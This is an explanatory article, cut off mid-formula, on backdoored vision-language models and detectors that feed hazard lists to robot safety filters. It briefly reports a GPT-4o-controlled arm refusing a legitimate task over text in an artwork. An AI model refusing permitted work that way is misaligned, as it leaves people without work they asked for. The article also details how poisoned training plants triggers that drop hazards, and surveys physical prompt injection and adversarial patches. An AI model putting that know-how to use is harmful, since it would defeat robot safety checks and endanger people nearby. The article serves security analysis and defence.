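# Backdoored vision-language models as a supply-chain risk for robot safety constraints

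## How a vision-language model sets limits on a robot's movement

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Some robots use one to identify nearby hazards. A separate program, the safety filter, then corrects the robot's commands to keep the robot away from the hazards the model named. The robot integrator, the company or team that combines the robot, sensors, models and software into a working installation, often downloads a model from someone else or pays for access to one, and someone may have tampered with that model beforehand. They could plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in view. For example, a backdoored model might list every hazard in a kitchen correctly but leave out the stove when a particular mug is on the counter.

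How much harm a backdoored model could do depends on how the rest of the robot uses its answer. Conventional safety software uses the positions of solid objects to keep the robot from hitting them. This works for walls and table legs but misses many ordinary dangers. A puddle has almost no height for a sensor to measure. A robot can ruin a laptop by spilling coffee from half a metre above it. A small robot can fit through the gaps in a row of traffic cones, though any person would understand that the area behind them is closed. Engineers can write rules for such cases by hand, but only for the cases they think of before the robot starts work. Since about 2024, several robotics groups have let a language or vision-language model write the rules while the robot is operating.

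### From a camera image to a list of hazards

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder et al., 2026) describes CORE, a system that contains every stage of the process and guides mobile robots through places for which they have no map. Suppose such a robot turns into an office corridor with a wet-floor sign. Its camera records a colour image and the distance to the surfaces in view. The vision-language model receives the colour image and fixed instructions to answer in a set form, which combines a kind of thing with one of four spatial operators (ON, NEAR, AROUND, BETWEEN). For the corridor, the model might return ON(floor) as a safe region and AROUND(wet_floor_sign) as an unsafe one, with a short written justification.

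This step, which turns an image into a list, is called constraint extraction. The output must follow a fixed format so that ordinary software can read it. One model tested, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, could not keep to the format and scored zero. Removing the written reasoning lowered accuracy over 100 test images from 85% to 77% on unsafe regions and from 91% to 61% on safe ones.

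CORE runs on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that it learned in training and that determine its behaviour. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. A common way to alter them is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as photographs of one company's warehouses. Training an adapter takes less computing power. An adapter is a small set of added parameters that changes the model's behaviour without changing the original weights, and people can distribute it as a separate file. The weights of a hosted model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, stay on its owner's servers, and the integrator sends images over the network and gets text back.

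The need for fast answers pushes robot builders towards small models on local hardware. Gemma 3 27B took 4.1 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, even when compressed to 4 bits per parameter. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers about two metres in that time. The 12-billion-parameter version took 2.2 seconds but got only 67% of the unsafe regions right. Qwen3-VL 30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that reasons at length before it answers, took 26.6 seconds and got 73% right, still below the larger Gemma's score.

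### From a name to a place in the room

CORE locates an object such as a "wet floor sign" in the image by passing the phrase to SAM 3, a segmentation model from Meta that marks the matching pixels. The spatial operator then adjusts the marked region. AROUND widens it by a margin, and BETWEEN fills in the area enclosed by several objects, so a row of cones becomes a closed zone. CORE combines all the regions that the vision-language model labelled safe, then removes any pixels in regions it labelled unsafe. This produces a map of the image that marks each pixel as safe or unsafe.

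CORE uses depth to turn the camera image into a floor plan. The camera's position and optics give a direction for each pixel, and the measured depth gives the distance to the surface in that direction. CORE places the resulting points in a grid of 0.2 m squares and marks a square as safe if at least half of the points that have landed in it are safe. A square with 30 safe points and 10 unsafe ones passes, so a few errors usually don't change the result. CORE then computes h(x), the signed distance from any position x to the edge of the safe area. This distance is positive inside the area and negative outside it, and the safety filter uses it as its input.

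Other systems use different components in the same order. In *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the vision-language model returns a single object name, such as "Red milk carton", which a detector called GroundingDINO uses as its search phrase. Depth data from two cameras then gives a cloud of points, and the software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses them. In both designs, the component that locates objects searches only for what the vision-language model has named, so a better detector can correct the estimated position of a named object but will not find one the model left out.

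### The safe set and the safety filter

Write x for the state of the robot, which in simple cases is just its position. Each hazard i contributes a function h_i(x) that is zero or positive where the robot may be and negative where it may not. The safe set C contains the states that satisfy all of them at once:

C = {x : h_1(x) ≥ 0 and h_2(x) ≥ 0 and … and h_N(x) ≥ 0}

*Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022) defines the safe set C as the intersection of the sets where h_i(x) ≥ 0. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) defines the complement, the failure set, as the union of forbidden regions that the robot derives from spoken instructions such as "do not go under tables". Under either definition, each hazard on the list can only remove states from those the robot may enter, and a hazard missing from the list removes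 none.

Knowing C is not enough to stay in it, because a robot that brakes only at the edge may brake too late. The usual remedy is a control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory for machines whose motion follows ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, u is the command, and f and g describe the machine. A function h is a control barrier function if, in every state, the robot has some available command that satisfies

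ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command u, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh with a constant gain γ, which *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses for all its filters. With this choice, the safety margin h can shrink no faster than γ times its current value. This hardly restricts the robot far from the hazard, but at the boundary, where h = 0, the margin cannot shrink at all.

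The safety filter sits between the robot's ordinary controller and its motors. The controller proposes a command u_nom, which may come from a route planner, a human with a joystick or a neural network. The filter looks for the command closest to it that meets the condition:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ḣ_i(x, u) ≥ −α_i(h_i(x)) for every i

If the proposed command already passes, the filter leaves it unchanged. The calculation is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. It takes 0.356 milliseconds per step in Hu and colleagues' system.

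The filter guarantees a property called forward invariance. Ames and colleagues state that if the robot starts inside C and every command meets the condition, it never leaves C. If noise or a modelling error pushes it out, commands that meet the same condition drive it back. The proof requires a correct model of how the robot moves and some regularity, for example that h is smooth and its slope does not vanish on the boundary.

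In practice, the safety guarantee depends on further conditions. *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (2023) warns that two constraints may each be satisfiable even when no command satisfies both. CORE avoids this problem because its robot can always stand still. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) points out that errors in the estimated state weaken the guarantee, and proposes a version of the condition that allows for them. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls for fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, and for a fallback when the optimisation fails.

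The theorem addresses whether the robot stays inside C and assumes that C excludes the dangerous places. Hu and colleagues begin their own theorem by assuming "accurate safety assessment", and Ravichandran and colleagues assume that perception identifies an unsafe region before the robot enters it. The mathematics downstream of the vision-language model is sound, but it does not check the list of hazards that the model supplies.

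### A hot pan one metre away

A small example shows the filter at work when the model does its job. A robot moves along a straight line from x = 0 at 0.5 m/s. A hot pan stands at x = 1.0 m. The vision-language model reports it, the segmenter and the depth camera place it correctly, and the integrator has set an exclusion radius of 0.3 m around hot surfaces. The robot must therefore stay at or below x = 0.7 m, which gives

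h(x) = 0.7 − x

The command u is the robot's speed, so h shrinks at exactly that speed and ḣ = −u. With a gain of 1 (per second) the condition reads −u ≥ −(0.7 − x), or

u ≤ 0.7 − x

At the start, the limit is 0.7 m/s and the robot's desired speed is 0.5 m/s, so the filter does nothing. After 0.4 seconds the robot reaches x = 0.2 m, where the limit has fallen to 0.5 m/s, and from there the filter sets the speed. One second later the robot is at about 0.52 m and has slowed to 0.18 m/s. After five seconds of braking it is a little over 3 mm short of the boundary and barely moving. Its position follows 0.7 − 0.5e^(−t), where t is the time in seconds since braking began, so it keeps approaching 0.7 m without ever passing it.

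The gain determines how early the robot starts braking. CORE uses a gain of 0.25, which would limit this robot to 0.175 m/s from the start. With the gain of 10 that Hu and colleagues chose for their arm, the robot would keep its full speed until x = 0.65 m and then brake hard. Both gains are equally safe in theory, but a real robot cannot change speed instantly, and a high gain leaves less room for a late measurement or a slow brake.

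The integrator sets the gain and the radius, but the constraint exists only because the model returned the word "pan". Without that word, the filter would have no h to enforce, and the robot would slow down only if a separate sensor triggered it.

### What the published systems have shown

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm fitted with such a filter. The arm relies on GPT-4o, a hosted language model, to identify dangers. The group scans the scene, divides it into objects and labels each by matching it to a fixed list of categories. GPT-4o receives these labels as text, without any images. For a cup of water and a laptop, its output lists "above" as an unsafe position and specifies that the arm should approach with caution and the cup should stay upright. The software turns "above the laptop" into a rounded block that extends from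 the keyboard to beyond the top of the arm's workspace.

The group checked GPT-4o's answers against a set of just over 50 constraints that people had judged correct. When asked about one pair of objects at a time, GPT-4o found 99% of them, though only 60% of the constraints it proposed were in the set. When asked for all the constraints at once, it found 78%. The group then had people steer the arm by hand, with 40 runs for each method. With a cup of water near some books, the arm broke a constraint 70% of the time without a filter and 65% of the time with a purely geometric one. With the semantic filter, it broke none in any scene. The system itself had produced the constraints used in this test, so the result is evidence about the filter, and the 99% figure is the relevant one for the quality of the hazard list.

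A person can also specify the hazard. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024), a user can tell the robot to avoid, say, "the area surrounded by caution tape". OWLv2, an open-weight detector that the group ran on its own graphics card, draws a box around the tape, and the system uses depth data to project the box onto the floor. A filter then uses reachability analysis to compute the states from which the robot could no longer avoid the forbidden area. In two simulated homes and one real test with tape, only the combination of spoken constraint and filter kept the robot within every limit. The size of the marked area depended heavily on wording. "Floormat and weights" marked out 0.83 times the true area, and "exercise station" about four times. The filter also needed three seconds to incorporate a new constraint, and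 an instruction that came too late could not keep the robot entirely out of the zone.

CORE does this without a person. Ravichandran and colleagues tested it in 60 runs in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area, and the planned route was unsafe in half of them. CORE succeeded in 95% of the 60 runs. A geometric filter succeeded in 50%, because it allowed every safe run and stopped none of the unsafe ones. On a four-legged Spot robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 86.6% of 30 runs.

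Two of the three failures in simulation happened because the vision-language model named the constraint too late, and none came from the filter. The group also calculates, from Gemma's error rate on 100 test images, that at least 90% of journeys will be safe. That estimate is a fair guide to accidental mistakes, but it would not cover a backdoor that causes mistakes in front of a chosen object.

Hu and colleagues attribute failures in much the same way. They added their filter to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and instructions directly into arm movements, and tested it on 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles in the way. The share of episodes without a collision rose from 18.7% to 77.9%, or from 17.1% to 68.9% when the arm could also rotate its gripper. The remaining collisions happened mainly because the system misidentified an obstacle, misjudged its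 position or underestimated its size. The system uses GLM-4.5V, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to name the obstacle.

The newest system, described in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026), uses GPT-4o again, this time with the image. GPT-4o first determines whether the arm should refuse the task outright, as with putting a metal cup in a microwave. If not, it lists pairs of objects and a spatial relation to avoid for each, such as a cup above a laptop. A filter then steers the arm around the resulting danger zone without using a control barrier function. In simulation, the arm finished its task without entering a danger zone in 81.4% of runs, compared with 51.7% for plain obstacle avoidance.

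The group compared seven hosted models before choosing GPT-4o, and their miss rates varied widely. With the group's structured format, GPT-4o missed 7.5% of hazards, OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 missed 3.8% at over four times the cost, and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 60.3%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 0.7% with a plain prompt and 23.6% with the structured format. Because these models normally miss a hazard now and then, an integrator who noticed a miss would have little reason to suspect sabotage.

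*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) gives the model a much smaller role. Geometric sensing defines the obstacles. A local copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another open-weight model from Alibaba, processes the camera image and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the robot should give way. That number lowers the gain, and a cap that depends only on distance and speed limits how high the gain can go. In matched scenes, the robot left 1.55 m around a person and 1.14 m around a harmless object of the same size in the same place. If the model's output is more than 1.8 seconds old, the robot uses the cap alone. A wrong output can remove the robot's extra caution or make it overly cautious, but it cannot remove an obstacle. The model cannot add an obstacle either, so the filter cannot account for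 a wet floor with no solid object on it.

Two of the six systems send their questions to a hosted model, and the other four use models with downloadable weights. In most of them, the model is a replaceable part. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues note that a stronger model can replace GPT-4o without changes to the rest of the system, and Chen and Chandra say the same of theirs. This makes upgrades easy, but it also means that when an integrator swaps one model file for another, the swap can change which places the robot treats as dangerous without any change to the controller's code.

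## What a backdoor is and how it differs from other failures

A backdoor has three parts: a trigger, a payload, and normal behaviour when the trigger is absent. The trigger is the feature of the input that switches the backdoor on, and the payload is what the model then does. In the kitchen example, the mug is the trigger and leaving out the stove is the payload. Backdoors are hard to notice because an integrator who tries the model in a hundred kitchens without that mug will see it behave normally.

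A trigger also has to work across many inputs. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes it as a pattern that an attacker can easily add to any input. For example, a mug would be a trigger if its presence made the model miss the stove in most photographs, but not if it did so in only one.

*Phantasia* (2026) puts the definition into symbols for vision-language models. Let x be an image, q the question about it, and T(x) the same image with the trigger added. A backdoored model f then satisfies

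f(x, q) = s and f(T(x), q) = s*

where s is the normal answer and s* contains some text that the attacker wants. A missing hazard is an absence of text, so the older and broader definition that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave in *BadNets* (2017) suits robots better. It only requires the triggered answer to differ from the one that an honestly trained model would give.

Researchers evaluate a backdoor by two measures. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a working backdoor has a success rate near 100% and a stealthy one leaves clean accuracy unchanged. *CBV* (2026) reports success rates of 82% to 88% on four vision-language models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model on Chen and Chandra's robot. When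 the trigger was present, that model described skiers resting in the snow as a group of dogs. In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), a backdoored LLaVA scored about as well as a clean copy on two standard benchmarks.

For a hazard list, the attack success rate means little without the model's ordinary miss rate. Suppose a model leaves the stove off its list for 95 of 100 images that contain the trigger mug. If its ordinary miss rate were 7.5%, as GPT-4o's was in Sosa Guzmán and colleagues' comparison, the mug would be the obvious cause. If it were 60.3%, as Claude Haiku 4.5's was, about 60 of the 95 omissions would probably have happened without the mug. A fair comparison uses the same scenes with and without the trigger.

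### How one network learns both behaviours

Training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make a loss small. The loss ℓ measures how far the network's answer is from the answer in the training data. Honest training uses only clean examples, while backdoor training adds a term for triggered ones:

L(θ) = average of ℓ(f_θ(x), y) over clean examples + λ × average of ℓ(f_θ(T(x)), y*) over triggered examples

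Here y is the correct answer, y* is the payload, and λ is a positive weight on the triggered examples. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) writes the objective as an unweighted sum over both sets, so the relative number of triggered examples determines their influence instead of λ.

The two terms might seem to conflict, since one rewards the network for reporting a hot pan and the other for leaving it out. But they apply to different images, and a network can satisfy both as long as it can tell a triggered image from a clean one. Consider a very simple classifier that gives each image a score w·x and reports a hot pan when the score is above zero. Now add a feature z, which is 0 in every ordinary image and 1 when the trigger is present, and change the score to

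score = w·x − bz

On ordinary images, b does not affect the score, so no test on them can reveal b. A clear picture of a pan might score 3. If the trigger is in view and b = 5, the score drops to −2 and the pan disappears from the list.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove that an attack of this kind works on linear classifiers when ordinary data leave some direction of the input space unused. They describe the result as "learning two classifiers in one". They also define a problem's memorization capacity, which is roughly the number of separate sets of unusual inputs to which a model can attach arbitrary labels while still classifying all the ordinary data correctly. The attack fails on some simple problems that have no such capacity. The proofs cover binary classifiers, but a vision-language model with billions of parameters probably has enough capacity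 for a backdoor. Choosing a trigger is harder for an attacker. Real kitchens contain mugs, so a network that reacted to every mug would fail ordinary tests, and the trigger has to be something rarer, such as one particular mug.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that adding clean data to a poisoned training set can produce a backdoor instead of preventing one. In its experiments on small models, some poisoned examples had little effect alone but produced a working backdoor once similar clean examples were added. The paper's explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the task with the trigger, so the model cannot learn which of the two goes with the payload until it is also trained on clean examples of the task without the trigger. Whether a file of training data is harmful can therefore depend on the other data in the training run.

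### The altered street-sign classifier

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the idea of a backdoored network because training was expensive, and many users paid someone else to do it or downloaded a finished network. In their scenario, the user tests the network on private images and rejects it if its accuracy is too low. The attacker controls the training but cannot change the architecture. The attacker therefore cannot attach a separate trigger detector and has to train the existing network's weights to detect the trigger.

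BadNets first put a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits, where a single bright pixel in the corner made the network read one digit as another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The paper then describes a detector trained on 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three categories: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Its backdoor was designed to make the detector read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the trigger was present. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower.

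| Sticker | Stop signs read as speed-limit signs | Average accuracy on clean signs |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% |

All three altered networks would probably have passed a test of average accuracy, although the average hid one clue to the tampering. The network with the bomb trigger had an accuracy of 76.3% on clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the unaltered network. Gu and colleagues also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They tested only one photograph, but it showed that a trigger added to training images by software could work as a physical object.

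The group then tested whether a backdoor would survive a change of task. They took a US network that misread signs with stickers and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, which have five categories. The resulting network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the sticker. A Swedish network built from a US network without the backdoor scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on stickered ones. The backdoor still reduced accuracy by about 13 points, but it did not make the network classify every stickered sign as one chosen sign. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from a version in which the group first amplified the backdoor, which also reduced accuracy on clean signs somewhat.

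The backdoor survived the retraining because three groups of neurons in the last of the early layers fired only when the sticker was present, much like the feature z in the simple classifier. The retraining left those layers unchanged, so it was a mild test of how long a backdoor lasts.

### Who has to act, when, and with what access

A robot can miss a hazard for several reasons other than a backdoor. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks partly by the stage at which the attacker acts and the access the attacker has. It lists backdoors separately from inputs crafted to fool a finished model, instructions hidden in a model's input, and poisoning that makes a model generally worse. It excludes ordinary inaccuracy because no attacker causes it.

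| Failure | Who acts | When | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Someone involved in making or supplying the model, then anyone who shows the trigger | Before installation, then while the robot runs | Training data, training process or weights, then a place in the camera's view |
| Recognition error | Nobody | – | – |
| Adversarial image | Someone who can reach the scene | After training | The model's weights or repeated queries to it, and a place in view |
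| Written instructions | Someone who can reach the scene | While the robot runs | A surface in view |
| Poisoning without a trigger | Someone who supplies training data | Before or during training | Part of the training data |

Ordinary recognition errors can resemble backdoors because they also depend on what else is in the picture. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe et al., 2025) measured how much vision-language models rely on companion objects, which usually appear alongside the object being recognised. Llama 3.2 recognised a fire hydrant 96% of the time in a street scene but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. On one set of everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects with their strongest companion object present and 67.6% without it. These gaps are large enough to matter for a robot that leaves the settings its model was trained on, but they are much smaller than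 the near-total change that a working backdoor produces.

An adversarial image exploits a weakness already in a model that no one has tampered with. The attacker computes a pattern that pushes the model towards a wrong answer, then prints the pattern. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the attacker can place one patch in the robot's view but cannot change the model's parameters or training data. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes a test in which a real robot arm was told to pick up a toy bee. With a printed patch on the wall, it picked up a watch instead in 8 of 15 trials. The attacker has to use whatever pattern the calculation produces, whereas someone who plants a backdoor can choose an object that belongs in the room as the trigger.

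Backdoor attacks and adversarial attacks also differ in who can use them. Anyone who studies a model without a backdoor can in principle find its adversarial patterns. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a backdoor that only people with a secret key can activate. A backdoor triggered by a mug lacks this protection, because anyone who puts the mug on the counter activates it, even by accident.

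Attacks that use written instructions need even less preparation. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes signs that redirect a model even though the attacker has no access to the model or to the user's requests. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested 20 such messages on a sorting robot. Masking all text in the image before it reached the model stopped every attack.

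Masking all text would also hide genuine warnings from the robot. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint, then refused a legitimate task because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". Masking text would still leave a robot exposed to a backdoor triggered by an object without text, such as a plain mug.

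Poisoning without a trigger is the easiest of these attacks to catch. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier attack that corrupted 10% of a jointly trained model's training data and made the model misclassify one class 99% of the time. An integrator would find the problem with even a brief test of that class.

### Cases that test the definition

Suppose that oven gloves in a model's training photographs usually lay beside pans captioned as cool, because people took the pictures after cooking. The model might learn that gloves mean a cool pan, and stop listing hot pans whenever gloves are in view. Nobody planted this behaviour, but it has a trigger and a payload, and the model behaves normally otherwise.

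*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counts a trigger as a backdoor even if nobody planted it. Its definition requires an accurate model and a single trigger that causes the wrong answer on most inputs without changing what a person would see in them. The group searched 56 normally trained models and found 315 such backdoors. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture moved 93.8% of 50,000 images into the same wrong class. In a model that rates film reviews, the word "tomatoes" flipped the rating of 90% of the test reviews. These results are good evidence that accidental triggers exist, but weaker evidence that an everyday object such as an oven glove could be one, because the group found its image triggers by optimization and most were patterns that would not appear in a kitchen.

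Wenger and colleagues searched two large image collections for everyday objects that often appear together, such as jeans and motorcycles. When they deliberately mislabelled pictures containing the trigger object, the trained networks assigned 68% of triggered test images to the wrong class. Networks trained without the false labels did this 0% of the time, so appearing together was not enough to create a trigger. This suggests that the gloves would become a trigger only if the captions were wrong about the pans in the photographs, or right about those pans but wrong about the ones the robot meets. Clarke and colleagues suggest another accidental route. A model trained on the outputs of several specialised models might pick up a flaw from one of them and show it only in that model's field.

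A lid on a pan is not a trigger, because it changes the correct answer. A model that stops listing "splashing oil" when the lid goes on is correct. Manoj and Blum exclude such cases by requiring that the trigger leave the correct label unchanged, or h*(T(x)) = h*(x), where h* is a perfect labeller. A cereal box that blocks the camera's view of the pan is not a trigger either, since a model without a backdoor would also miss the pan.

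Covering a pan stops oil from splashing, but the pan can still burn a hand. If the model reliably drops both "splashing oil" and "hot surface" when the pan is covered, the first omission is correct, but the lid is acting as a trigger for the second. An integrator can tell the two apart only with a written rule about which hazards a lid removes.

A trigger can also consist of two common objects, such as a blue mug next to a pair of oven gloves, neither of which has any effect alone. This fits Gu and colleagues' definition, in which a trigger can be any property of the input that the attacker chooses. Tao and colleagues' examples include a planted backdoor in which an aeroplane in a picture of a car makes the model answer "cat". Pairs are much harder to search for than single objects, because a kitchen with 100 kinds of object has 4,950 possible pairs.

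Common triggers sometimes appear by chance, which is a drawback for the attacker. Suppose a model normally misses 7.5% of hot pans, 2% of the pictures with a hot pan contain both trigger objects, and the backdoor causes a miss in 90% of those. The overall miss rate rises to about 9.2%. A test on 100 images could not distinguish that increase from chance, but a year of operating records might.

The last case is a developer who plants a hidden trigger with good intentions. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) proposes such triggers for keeping safety rules in place after a customer fine-tunes a model, for restricting access and for proving ownership. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), defenders plant them as traps for attackers. A developer might also train a model to stop listing hot surfaces when a service technician's orange badge is in view, so that technicians can test the arm near a stove, and never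 mention it. The result is still a backdoor, and a visitor in an orange jacket might set it off. If the developer disclosed the exception, an integrator could test it, restrict it or ask for a model without it.

### Whether intent matters to the integrator

An integrator can see what a model does but usually has to guess why. The security company CrowdStrike faced this problem with DeepSeek-R1, a language model from China. In CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the model wrote secure code for a payment task, but insecure code when the prompt added that the customer was a financial institution in Tibet. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, CrowdStrike ran 30,250 tests and found that politically sensitive words could raise the likelihood of insecure code by 50%. Lawfare reports that CrowdStrike thinks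 DeepSeek probably did not plant this behaviour deliberately and suspects it is a side effect of political training. Attempts to repair a model can also leave hidden triggers behind. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), three common remedies for misbehaving language models appeared to work, but the misbehaviour returned in certain contexts.

Intent makes little difference when an integrator is deciding whether a robot can safely run with a model. The safety filter lacks the same constraint whether the omission was planned or accidental, and an attacker who discovers an accidental trigger can use it just as well as a planted one.

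Intent matters more for estimating how often the failure will occur. An accidental trigger appears whenever gloves and hot pans happen to be together, so a long trial in the actual kitchen gives a fair estimate. An attacker can keep the mug away during the trial and bring it in afterwards, so a trial without incidents is much weaker evidence of safety. Intent also affects what the integrator should do after finding a trigger. Better training data may fix an accidental one. If someone planted it, the same model may contain others, and the integrator has reason to distrust everything else from that supplier.

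## Dropped hazards and regions relabelled as safe

A backdoor in a constraint-extraction model is most dangerous when it gives the robot too much room to move. Its payload can make the model omit a hazard from its list or relabel the hazard with a weaker limit, for example by describing part of a spill as dry floor. A backdoored model could also invent hazards, but that would restrict the robot's movement and at worst leave it stuck in an inconvenient place.

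### How each payload enlarges the safe set

The safe set C requires h_i(x) ≥ 0 for every hazard i. If the model omits hazard k, the filter works with a different set:

C_omit = {x : h_i(x) ≥ 0 for every i except k}

Every state in C meets all N conditions, so it also meets these N − 1, and C_omit contains all of C. C_omit also contains the states that only hazard k excluded, where h_k(x) < 0 and the other conditions hold. If a knife block beside the pan already excludes the same stretch of counter, the attacker gains little by omitting the pan.

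Relabelling replaces h_k with a function g_k that is at least as large everywhere. Wherever h_k allowed the robot to go, g_k allows it too, so

C ⊆ C_relabel ⊆ C_omit

Omitting a hazard is the extreme case, in which g_k is positive everywhere. In a milder case, the model might label a hot pan as a plate. If the exclusion distance is 0.3 m for hot surfaces and 0.05 m for crockery, the robot may then come as close as 0.05 m to the pan.

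The filter's proof still holds after either change, but for the wrong set, which is larger than C. A robot that starts in C also starts in the larger set, and the filter keeps it there, but the robot can now leave C. Omitting a hazard also removes a condition, which gives the optimiser more commands to choose from. Its correction at any given state can therefore only shrink or stay the same, and constraints are less likely to conflict.

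CORE, the system for mobile robots, is harder to attack by omission alone because it keeps a region closed until the model labels it safe. If the model omits a wet-floor sign, the wet patch opens only because the model has also returned ON(floor), which covers the patch. The attacker would also need a false safe label to send the robot onto a loading ramp that the model had not labelled safe.

### The hot pan again, and a spill

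In the earlier example, the filter kept a robot driving at 0.5 m/s from passing x = 0.7 m, 0.3 m short of a hot pan. This time the trigger mug is on the counter, so the model leaves the pan off its list. The filter has no condition to impose and passes every command through unchanged. The robot crosses the exclusion boundary after 1.4 seconds and reaches the pan after 2 seconds. If the pan had been on the list, the robot would still be 0.4 m away after 2 seconds, moving at 0.1 m/s.

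The filter raises no alarm. It has made no correction, it has found a permitted command at every step, and h has stayed positive for every hazard it was given.

Suppose that liquid covers the floor from x = 1.0 m to x = 1.6 m, and the integrator wants a margin of 0.2 m, so h(x) = 0.8 − x. With the trigger in view, the system marks only the far 0.2 m as liquid and the rest as floor. The filter measures its margin from the edge of the shrunken mask, at 1.4 m, and enforces g(x) = 1.2 − x instead. With a gain of 1, the robot keeps its full speed until x = 0.7 m, where the correct mask would have held it to 0.1 m/s. It then brakes smoothly and enters the liquid at 0.2 m/s, about 2.3 seconds after setting off. It settles 20 cm inside the liquid, but the filter's log would show an ordinary stop in front of a hazard.

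CORE's floor plan counts a square as safe even if up to half of its points are unsafe, so relabelling only some points could make the whole square count as safe. In a square of 40 spill points, an attacker would need to relabel only 20 as floor.

### Detectors that lose objects

A detector draws a labelled box around each object it finds. Several robot systems use a detector to locate the hazards that the vision-language model names, so a backdoor in the detector can remove a constraint even when the model names every hazard. *ODPure* (2026) distinguishes attacks that give an object the wrong label, attacks that make its box disappear, and attacks that produce a box where there is no object. When the object is a hazard, the first kind of attack relabels it and the second omits it.

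Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) introduced these attacks in *BadDet*. To make people disappear, they altered 20% of the training images, pasting a small chessboard pattern onto each person and deleting that person's box from the annotations. The pattern then hid between 55% and 80% of people from two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, on two collections of everyday photographs. It hid fewer than 5% from unaltered detectors, so it did not work simply by covering people up. After further training on clean images from another collection, the pattern still hid 63% and 51% of people from the two backdoored detectors.

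Hiding a real object was harder than making the model detect one that wasn't there. A similar pattern produced a phantom person more than 95% of the time, but when Chan and colleagues tried to hide sheep, which appear in far fewer training images than people do, they succeeded only 37% of the time. Hot pans and spills are probably also relatively rare in training images, which would hamper an attacker who can only contribute training data.

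A later attack called Detector Collapse can use a single backdoor to make objects disappear, change class and appear from nowhere across a whole scene, according to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026). In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) describe another attack, which leaves the annotations correct. It pastes the trigger onto empty background, so the detector learns to treat the trigger as a sign that no object is there.

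Dunnett and colleagues also found that the older attacks were weaker than they had seemed. A detector can draw two boxes around one object, and the usual success rate counts an attack as successful if either box has the attacker's label. By that measure, BadDet's relabelling worked on over 99% of triggered objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. But the detectors also drew a box with the true class around between 45% and 76% of those objects. A robot that avoids everything labelled "pan" would still avoid a pan that had a second box labelled "plate".

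Their own attack changes the training loss as well as the data. For each predicted box that overlaps a triggered object, it adds the penalty

−log[1 − σ(z − τ)]

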